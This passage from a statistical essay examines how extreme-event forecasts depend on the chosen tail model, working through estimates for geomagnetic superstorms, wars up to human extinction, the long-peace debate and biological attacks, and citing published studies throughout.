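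The best-known estimate of the chance of an extreme geomagnetic storm is 12 percent per decade, which Riley derived from a power law in *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (2012). David Roodman challenged this estimate in a 2015 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he fitted a power law and a GPD to 373 storms. He revised his GPD estimate in *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”* (2017), after finding that methods designed for large samples had made his interval too narrow. Jeffrey Love and colleagues used a log-normal in *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics* (2015), and *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (Riley and Love, 2017) compared the log-normal with a power law.

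| Estimate | Curve | Chance of a Carrington-size storm per decade | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley (2012) | Power law | 12% | Not in the published summary |
| Open Philanthropy (2015) | Power law | 17.6% | 9.4–31.8% |
| Open Philanthropy (2015) | GPD | 0.33% | 0–4.0% |
| Roodman (2017) | GPD, corrected | 0.70% | 0–11.6% |
| Love and colleagues (2015) | Log-normal | 10.7% | 4.1–21.4% |
| Riley and Love (2017) | Power law | 10.3% | 0.9–18.7% |
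| Riley and Love (2017) | Log-normal | 3.0% | 0.6–9.0% |

(The 2015 log-normal figures convert a published rate of 1.13 storms per century, with an interval of 0.42 to 2.41.)

In Roodman's 2015 analysis, the power law gives a probability about fifty times that of the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) when both are fitted to the same storms. But the two log-normal estimates also differ by a factor of more than three, so agreeing on which distribution to use would not settle the forecast.

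None of these curves rests on a mechanism as well established as plate motion. Riley assumed that the power law continues to larger storms, and Riley's 2014 slides, *On the Probability of Occurrence of Extreme Space Weather Events*, introduce the curve with the line "Nature loves Power Law Distributions". Roodman objected that solar physics does not guarantee a power law, but he also chose his curve without a physical argument, relying on the extreme value theorem and a better fit. The log-normal has the best claim to a physical rationale. *Some experiments in extrapolating magnetic-storm intensities to extreme 100-year values*, a 2019 conference abstract, argues for it "on physical grounds" and objects that researchers usually apply extreme value theory with little physical motivation.

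Vasyliūnas (2013), in *Time scale of the largest imaginable magnetic storm*, proposes a physical ceiling of about 2,500 nT on storm intensity, assuming that the pressure of the Earth's magnetic field limits the pressure a storm can build up around the planet. Love (2021), in *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities*, fitted one curve with that ceiling and two without it. All three described the data well, and the one with the ceiling gave the lowest chances of a superstorm. However, the ceiling is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, so treating it as exactly 2,500 nT makes the forecast look more precise than it is. Love (2019), in *Some experiments in extreme-value statistical modeling of magnetic superstorm intensities*, also found the data since 1957 insufficient for a useful estimate of any upper limit, so the ceiling cannot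 be checked against the record.

Older storms are more informative than any of these arguments. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) ranks the 1872 storm with those of 1859 and 1921 as the three largest in observational history. In the 167 years since the 1859 storm, there have been two others, or about 11 percent per decade. If the true chance were 0.70 percent per decade, the probability of two or more in that time would have been about 1 in 160. So the power law seems to have come closer than the GPD, even though no mechanism supports it. *Using the aa index over the last 14 solar cycles*, which relies on a cruder index with a much longer history, estimates that a storm of about 809 nT occurs once in 151 years, or 6 percent per decade.

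These old storms are hard to measure. Readings for 1872 suggest 834 nT at one observatory and 1,402 nT at another. Love and colleagues (2024) put the Carrington event at 866 or 964 nT, depending on whether they include its most extreme reading. The storm of May 2024 doesn't help much in estimating rarer storms, since Elvidge and Themens (2025), in *The Probability of the May 2024 Geomagnetic Superstorm*, found that storms of its magnitude occur about once in 12.5 years.

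### Ten theories of a ceiling that may not exist

Space physicists had also believed that part of the Earth's response to the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun, levels off when the wind is very strong, and they had ten theories to explain why. Sivadas, Sibeck and colleagues (2022), in *Regression to the Mean can Explain Saturation of Geomagnetic Storms*, argue that the levelling off comes from measurement error. *Nature* published the final version in July 2026.

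Spacecraft measure the solar wind about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, and the wind changes before it arrives. An extremely high reading is more likely to overstate the wind that reaches the Earth than to understate it. Suppose both the wind and the errors are log-normal, and the errors vary half as much as the wind on a logarithmic scale. A reading of 10 times the typical wind then corresponds to a true value of about 6.3 times, and a reading of 100 times to about 40. The Earth's response therefore seems to weaken at extreme readings even if it is proportional to the wind that arrives.

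In the real data, the errors also depend on the wind's strength and travel time, which flattens the curve further. After Sivadas and colleagues corrected for this, the response was a straight line up to the strongest winds with enough data. Extending the line to still stronger winds gives about twice the impact scientists had expected. This is also an extrapolation, and one co-author cautions in the Space.com report *Are we underestimating the threat of solar storms?* that data on such extreme cases are limited. The finding concerns electric currents near the poles and does not overturn the 2,500 nT limit, but it does show how easily researchers can find mechanisms for a pattern that isn't there.

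### Dragon-kings

A tail can also be heavier at the very top than the rest of the curve implies. In 2009 Didier Sornette introduced the name "dragon-king" for an event that is far larger than the others because an additional process amplified it. One of his examples is Paris, which is much larger than expected from the sizes of other French cities. The second peak that Kornbluth and colleagues found in simulated blackouts has the same form. In such cases, extrapolating from smaller events underestimates the risk, whichever curve the analyst picks. Sornette thought the additional process might give warning signs that ordinary large events do not.

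A large gap at the top of a list is weak evidence for a dragon-king, because power laws produce such gaps by chance. Under a power law with exponent α, the largest event is at least $g$ times the second largest with probability $g^{-(\alpha-1)}$. The 9/11 attack killed about 5.5 times as many people as the next deadliest in the RAND-MIPT data, and with α = 2.4 a gap at least that wide has a 9 percent chance. The attack is a much stronger candidate for a dragon-king under the thin-tailed fit that Reich and Porter obtained above 100 deaths. But if it came from a separate process, its near-zero probability under the fit to other attacks doesn't show that another attack of that size is unlikely.

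The forecaster would then have to estimate the rate of the separate process from its own record of one event in forty years. That gives a 22 percent chance of another within a decade, with a 95 percent interval from 0.6 to 75 percent. The hypothesis is a good reason to distrust a low estimate, but a precise estimate would require identifying the additional process and measuring how often it operates.

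### What carries over to social events

Plate motion builds up strain between earthquakes at a speed that satellites can measure, and earthquakes have to release it. No one has measured the similar build-up of tension between states that theories of self-organized criticality assume, and nothing requires a given amount of tension to end in a given number of deaths.

Even a known budget would locate the cutoff only for some kinds of event. It does so for earthquakes because α is below 2, so the largest ones account for most of the total. The same would be true of wars, where α = 1.53 and a maximum ten times higher nearly triples the average size. For terrorist attacks, where α = 2.4, raising the power law's maximum from 2,749 deaths to 27,490 would raise the average for attacks above the ten-death threshold only from 31 deaths to 34. An analyst who knew the long-run death toll to within 10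 percent still couldn't tell which maximum was right.

Schoenberg suggested that terrorism researchers borrow the tapered Pareto from seismology, but they would gain less from it than seismologists do because they have no independent measurement to fix the cutoff. They would have to estimate it from attacks alone, and seismologists could not estimate theirs precisely from earthquakes alone, even with nearly eight times as many events. Schoenberg also raised the problem that people may react to a terrorism forecast in ways that make it come true or fail. Seismologists don't have this problem because forecasts don't change how fast plates move.

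The work on floods is a more promising model for attacks because it needs no conserved quantity. Researchers could measure how the potential toll of a plot grows with planning time, or how many people gather within reach of a weapon, as hydrologists measure how a river falls after rain. Any limit has to come from such measurements, because basing it on the worst attack so far would repeat the mistake on Japan's hazard map.

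## Extrapolating to wars larger than any on record

The power law for interstate wars has no upper end, so a forecaster can use it to estimate the chance of a war that kills everyone alive. Such a war would be about 480 times the size of the Second World War. With α = 1.53 above 7,061 battle deaths, the chance that a war in the tail reaches 8 billion deaths is

$$P(8\times10^9) = \left(\frac{8\times10^9}{7061}\right)^{-0.53} \approx 0.0006$$

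or about 1 in 1,600. For the size of the Second World War, the same formula gives 0.016, or 1 in 61. Only 51 of the 95 wars in the record are in the tail, so both figures have to be multiplied by 0.54 to get the chance for any new war. The results are about 1 in 114 for a second war of that size and 1 in 3,000 for a war with 8 billion deaths. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made a similar estimate in his book *Only the Dead* (2019) and got almost the same answer, at least 3 in 10,000 per war.

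A new interstate war began every 1.91 years on average between 1823 and 2003, which implies about 52 wars in a century. The chance that at least one of them matches the Second World War is then 37 percent, and the chance that at least one kills 8 billion people is 1.7 percent. Clauset's estimate of the first probability is higher, at 43 percent, because he averages over many bootstrap fits, and the fits with low exponents raise the average more than those with high exponents lower it.

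Other assumptions about the coming decades change the result by a modest factor. If a forecaster doubles Braumoeller's figure to allow for civilian deaths and expects a new war every two years, the chance of extinction over 77 years is 2.3 percent. If wars instead begin only every five years and are half as likely to escalate, it is 0.5 percent. A forecaster who gives the more peaceful case a weight of 65 percent gets about 1 percent. All of these estimates assume that the power law holds up to 480 times the size of the largest war on record.

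### How the answer moves with the model

Only the tail model changes between rows of the table. The rate of new wars and the share in the tail stay fixed. The first three rows use the fitted exponent and the values one standard error above and below it. Many log-normals would fit, and the one in the table has σ = 5.4 and gives the same chance of a war the size of the Second World War as the power law does. The last two rows add a cutoff to the power law with α = 1.53.

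| Tail model | Chance that a tail war matches the Second World War | Chance that a tail war kills 8 billion | Chance of 8 billion deaths in one war, per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1.53 | 1 in 61 | 1 in 1,600 | 1.7% |
| Power law, α = 1.46 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 610 | 4.5% |
| Power law, α = 1.60 | 1 in 105 | 1 in 4,300 | 0.65% |
| Log-normal | 1 in 61 | 1 in 6,300 | 0.44% |
| Cutoff at 1 billion deaths | 1 in 62 | 1 in 4.8 million | 0.0006% |
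| Cutoff at 100 million deaths | 1 in 72 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Uncertainty in the exponent alone changes the century estimate by a factor of seven. A cutoff matters far more, because a cutoff at 100 million deaths nearly rules out extinction but barely changes the chance of a war the size of the Second World War.

Yearly deaths lead to the same problem. The share of humanity killed in a year is arguably the best measure for extinction, because a war that killed 8 billion people over a century would leave time for births to replace them. The world's population grew by about 5 percent between 1939 and 1945 despite the Second World War. Fitting 111 kinds of distribution to the deadliest tenth of the years from 1816 to 2014, and assuming that soldiers make up half of all war deaths, gives an annual chance of extinction between zero and about 3 percent, depending on the distribution.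 The power law gives 0.012 percent, close to the result from deaths per war, and the generalized Pareto distribution gives zero.

The disagreement is then about how to combine the fits. Among the 100 best fits, the median annual risk is about 1 in 16 trillion, while the mean is about 1 in 760.

One argument for using the median is that a few extreme models can dominate a mean, and their implications can be hard to believe. Under a power law with α = 1.53, a war that had killed 800 million people would have a 30 percent chance of going on to kill all 8 billion. Someone who finds that absurd should give the power law little weight for wars this large.

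But a forecast weighted by each model's probability still gives some weight to the minority with very heavy tails, whereas a median gives them none. If the power law has a 10 percent chance of holding throughout the extrapolated range and every alternative implies no risk, the estimated risk over the century is 0.17 percent. The estimate would fall to the median's figure only if the power law were nearly certain to fail.

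The fits alone can't justify that certainty. They use about 20 years of data, and the two world wars cover 12 calendar years, so more than half of the data probably come from two events. A record of deaths from asteroid impacts over the same two centuries would also imply practically no chance of an impact that kills a billion people. Astronomers instead estimate that risk from craters and telescope surveys. Forecasters of war likewise need evidence about what would make a very large war possible or impossible.

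### The limit set by world population

The one limit that nobody disputes is the number of people alive. Cirillo and Taleb build it into their model by replacing each death toll $Y$ with

$$Z = L + H\,\ln\frac{H-L}{H-Y}$$

where $L$ is the smallest toll in the data and $H$ is the world's population. For a war that kills a small part of humanity, $Z$ is almost equal to $Y$. As $Y$ approaches $H$, $Z$ grows without limit. They can therefore fit an unbounded heavy-tailed curve to $Z$ and convert the result back into death tolls that never exceed $H$.

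The bound barely reduces the estimated risk of near-extinction. If $Z$ follows the power law with α = 1.53 and $H$ is 8 billion, the chance of a war that kills half of humanity is only 16 percent lower than under the unbounded power law. The chance that a tail war leaves no more than eight survivors is about 1 in 8,100, a fifth of the unbounded estimate for 8 billion deaths. Under the formula, no war can kill more people than exist, but killing the last few million is hardly more difficult than killing the first few billion, even though the last survivors would be the hardest to reach.

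The data also cover only soldiers' deaths, and no army could include all 8 billion people. In a war of extinction, most of the victims would be civilians killed by bombardment, hunger or disease. The Second World War killed more than 70 million people, over four times its battle deaths. At that ratio, a war with 1.9 billion battle deaths would kill 8 billion people, and the power law's estimate would rise from 1.7 to 3.7 percent per century. But nothing suggests that the ratio would hold. Deaths from a famine after a nuclear war would depend on harvests and food stocks, which are unrelated to the process that produced the recorded battle deaths.

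### What could stop a war from growing

Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky proposed two reasons why the largest wars might be rarer than a power law implies. The first is that as a war continues, it draws in more of the population, and those who suffer from it press their government to end it. Their main example is Germany from 1916 to 1918, which had strikes, food shortages and a naval mutiny. The second is that the international system contains a limited number of states, possible alliances and weapons, and commanders can manage only so many fronts at once.

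Both limits are plausible for long conventional wars, but neither has a numerical estimate. Public pressure did not stop the Second World War from becoming about twice as deadly as the First, and because it takes years to build, it would do little in a war that killed most of its victims within days.

From their fitted lines, they projected maximum sizes of about 2.3 million deaths for a civil war and about 19 million for an international war. Each figure is the point where the line reaches a count of one, which is the size that about one war in a record of that length should exceed, so it is not a real limit. For international wars, a record twice as long would raise the figure to about 66 million, even if nothing about war had changed.

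A real limit on the size of wars might show up in how large wars develop. If the deadliest wars tended to shrink over time, as large civil wars do, the tail of the size distribution should bend down. Clauset and colleagues saw no such tendency in interstate wars, but their yearly data included no world war, so this finding is not evidence that a war ten times the size of the Second World War would keep growing.

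The case for a heavy tail rests partly on modern weapons. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have killed most of humanity, however long a war lasted. The Paraguayan War of 1864–1870 may have killed more than half of Paraguay's people (estimates vary widely), but its armies could not have done the same on other continents. Nuclear missiles, engineered pathogens and perhaps autonomous weapons controlled by AI have weakened or removed that limit on how many people a war can kill.

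This argument shows that a very large war is physically possible, but it doesn't establish that the probability of one lies on the curve fitted to past wars. The size of a nuclear war would depend mostly on how many warheads each side launched, what they hit and how the climate responded, whereas the wars in the record grew out of battles. Fear of nuclear war also makes nuclear-armed states more cautious about escalating small clashes. Nuclear weapons may therefore make medium-sized wars between great powers rarer while making the worst case much worse. The distribution of war sizes would then have two separate peaks, and a curve fitted to the smaller wars could put the probability of a very large one too high or too low.

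### Has the tail changed before?

The extrapolation assumes that the process producing wars stays the same. It has changed at least once, according to *Testing Clausewitz* (2011), by Lars-Erik Cederman, Camber Warren and Didier Sornette. The paper tests the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's idea that the French Revolution transformed war by involving whole nations instead of small professional armies. It finds that severe wars became more common from about that time and attributes the change to nationalism and mass mobilization. Mass mobilization provides a mechanism for this shift in the tail, because a state that can conscript its population can replace an army it has lost.

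Clauset begins his record in 1823, after that change. Extending his fit backwards would fail in any case. He estimates that the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years, with a 5 percent chance of one within 400 years and a 95 percent chance within 11,000. Interviewed in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* (2018), he argued that the rules of conflict must have changed at some point, because no such war has ever happened. Fewer than a billion people were alive before about 1800, so the absence of such a war is weaker evidence than it seems. But the smaller population also supports his conclusion, because a curve that gave such a war the same chance in the Middle Ages as today cannot be right. He warned against using the estimated waiting times as predictions.

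### The dispute over the long peace

The great powers have avoided another world war since 1945, a period the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the "long peace". If the tail of the distribution of war sizes became thinner after 1945, extrapolating from the whole record overstates the present risk of very large wars.

The raw counts suggest that the rate of large wars fell after 1939. Clauset calls a war large if it causes at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter of the record. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years. Five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

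To test whether chance could explain the long peace, Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, kept the historical starting dates of all 95 wars and drew each war's size at random from the whole record. Of these simulated histories, 62 percent contained a 64-year stretch with no more than five large wars, and 11 percent contained a burst as violent as 1914–1939. A peace like the current one would therefore be expected somewhere in a record this long, even if the risk never changed. Clauset calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

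That long wait also means that a fall in the risk could go unnoticed for more than a century, so the test gives little reason to believe that the risk has stayed constant. Cirillo and Taleb also report no trend in the time between very large conflicts, but their test treats two thousand years as a single period. Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, compare this to flipping a fair coin 500 times and then a coin with a 30 percent chance of heads 65 times. Someone who looked only at the total would probably miss the switch. They add that nobody else can check the result, because Cirillo and Taleb have not released their data.

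Spagat and van Weezel ran a different test. They divided each war's deaths by the world's population, included civil wars, and compared the share of very large wars before and after a chosen date. Their preferred list has 362 wars up to 1945, of which only the Second World War killed as many as 781 people per 100,000. If each of the 212 later wars also had a 1 in 362 chance of reaching that size, the chance that none of them would is

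$$\left(1-\frac{1}{362}\right)^{212} \approx 0.56$$

which is no evidence of change. They repeated the test at every smaller size. With the break at 1945, the p-value never fell below 0.05. With the break at 1950 it did so for a wide range of sizes, and in places it fell below 0.01.

Much of the difference comes from the second phase of the Chinese civil war and the Korean War. Both began between 1945 and 1950, so moving the date puts them in the more violent period. Choosing a date after seeing which wars fall on each side makes a change look more certain than it is.

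Two other groups avoided this problem by estimating the date of the change from the data. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes, not just the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely year of change. Fagan (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found signs of change around both 1910 and 1950. Together with Spagat and van Weezel's result, these studies make a real change more likely than Clauset's test alone suggests. But the evidence is strongest for moderately large wars. For wars at least as deadly as the First World War, Spagat and van Weezel agree with Clauset that there is too little data for a strong conclusion.

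The results also depend on whether war deaths are counted in absolute numbers or as a share of world population. Spagat and van Weezel find much weaker evidence of decline without the adjustment for population. Clauset objects that dividing by world population amounts to assuming that a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Spagat and van Weezel correctly reply that the adjusted figure is the right one for the risk to an average person. Although the adjustment strengthens the evidence of decline, it doubles the estimated risk of extinction, given the same exponent and the same chance of a war that matches the Second World War. By their figures, that war killed 0.78 percent of humanity, so a war of extinction would be 128 times as large in relative terms, compared with 480 times in absolute terms.

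None of these tests can show whether wars in the far tail are still possible. Spagat and van Weezel point out that the data would fit equally well if wars with more than 5 million battle deaths had become almost impossible after 1945. Under the unchanged power law, there would be a 50 percent chance of seeing no war that large in 80 years, given the historical rate of new wars. If such wars had become impossible, the chance would be 100 percent. Their absence since 1945 is therefore only twice as likely if they have become impossible as it is under the unchanged power law. Someone who began with even odds should now give the unchanged power law a weight of one third, which lowers the century estimate from 1.7 to about 0.6 percent.

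Clauset finds the apparent stability of war puzzling because populations, weapons and the number of states have changed so much since 1823. He suggests that opposing trends may have cancelled out, with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia offsetting peace among European powers. If so, the stability is a coincidence, and forecasters have no reason to expect it to continue.

### The number of new wars

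Since the record ended, interstate wars have begun less often than the recorded rate of one every 1.91 years. That rate implies 11 or 12 new wars from 2004 to 2025, but only two clearly passed 1,000 battle deaths: the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan in 2020 and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 India fought Pakistan, Israel fought Iran, and Thailand fought Cambodia, but none of these conflicts clearly reached that threshold. Even if disputed cases raised the total to five, the chance of so few wars at the old rate would be about 3 percent, assuming that wars begin independently.

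If wars occur at a rate of two every 22 years, the power law's estimated probability of a war with 8 billion deaths falls from 1.7 to 0.3 percent per century. That adjustment may be too large, because the decline could be mostly in small wars. Conflict in general has not declined. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, then the most since 1946, but most of them were within countries.

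The historical rate is uncertain too. For the years before 1920, the Correlates of War list in practice includes only states that had formal diplomatic relations with Britain and France, so it leaves out the three Anglo-Afghan wars. The list that Spagat and van Weezel prefer has 136 interstate wars from 1816 to 2007, or one every 1.4 years. If that list is better, the recent fall is even steeper.

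The war in Ukraine also tests an older forecast. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky used the gaps between the 13 largest international wars to project that such wars could start at most 25 to 30 years apart. The smallest war on their list killed about 204,000 soldiers, and the most recent was the Iran-Iraq War, which began in 1980. The next international war to kill that many soldiers was probably the one in Ukraine, 42 years later. The projection failed for the same reason as their estimate of the maximum war size. In both cases, they treated the point where a fitted line reaches a count of one as a limit.

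### Biological attacks

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie extrapolated in the same way to biological attacks in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They called the method naive and offered it as one of several rough estimates. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons they used an exponent equivalent to α = 1.5, starting from a single death. The share of attacks that would kill more than 5 billion people is then

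$$(5\times10^9)^{-0.5} \approx 0.000014$$

They assumed one attack a year and a 10 percent chance that 5 billion deaths would eventually lead to extinction, which gives an annual risk of about 1.4 in a million.

For biological warfare they used an exponent equivalent to α = 1.41, again starting from one death, and found that about 1 in 10,000 wars would kill more than 5 billion people. If a new war starts every two years, with a 10 percent chance that biological weapons were the cause and a 10 percent chance of extinction afterwards, the annual risk of extinction is about 5 in 10 million.

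The second calculation starts the curve too low, because the war data include only wars with at least 1,000 deaths. Starting the same curve at 1,000 makes the result 17 times higher. Clauset's fit, which has a steeper exponent and a higher threshold, gives about 4 in 10,000 wars, four times the original figure.

The estimate for terrorism is much more fragile. If biological attacks had the exponent of terrorism in general, α = 2.4, the share that killed more than 5 billion people would be about 500 million times smaller. Too few deadly biological attacks have occurred to estimate the exponent with any confidence. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of essays, *Exaggerating the Risks*, that published estimates of extinction risk, including those for biological threats, are generally too high. The assumed 10 percent chance of extinction is easy to dispute because it is a round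 number for an event that nobody has observed.

But a low estimate from the same curve would be no better founded. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 harmed only those exposed to the spores, who did not pass the disease on. A contagious pathogen spreads as a branching process, so an outbreak below the critical point dies out. If each infected person infects two others at first, and nobody is immune or takes precautions, the outbreak stops only after about 80 percent of the population has caught the disease. Outbreaks therefore tend to be either small or enormous, with no power law connecting the two.

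To kill 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people, such a pathogen would have to kill about 78 percent of those it infected. Biologists can study whether a pathogen could be that deadly and still spread, and health officials can estimate how far isolation and vaccines would slow it. Their findings would be directly relevant to estimating the size of the worst attack, for which the death tolls of past attacks are almost no help.
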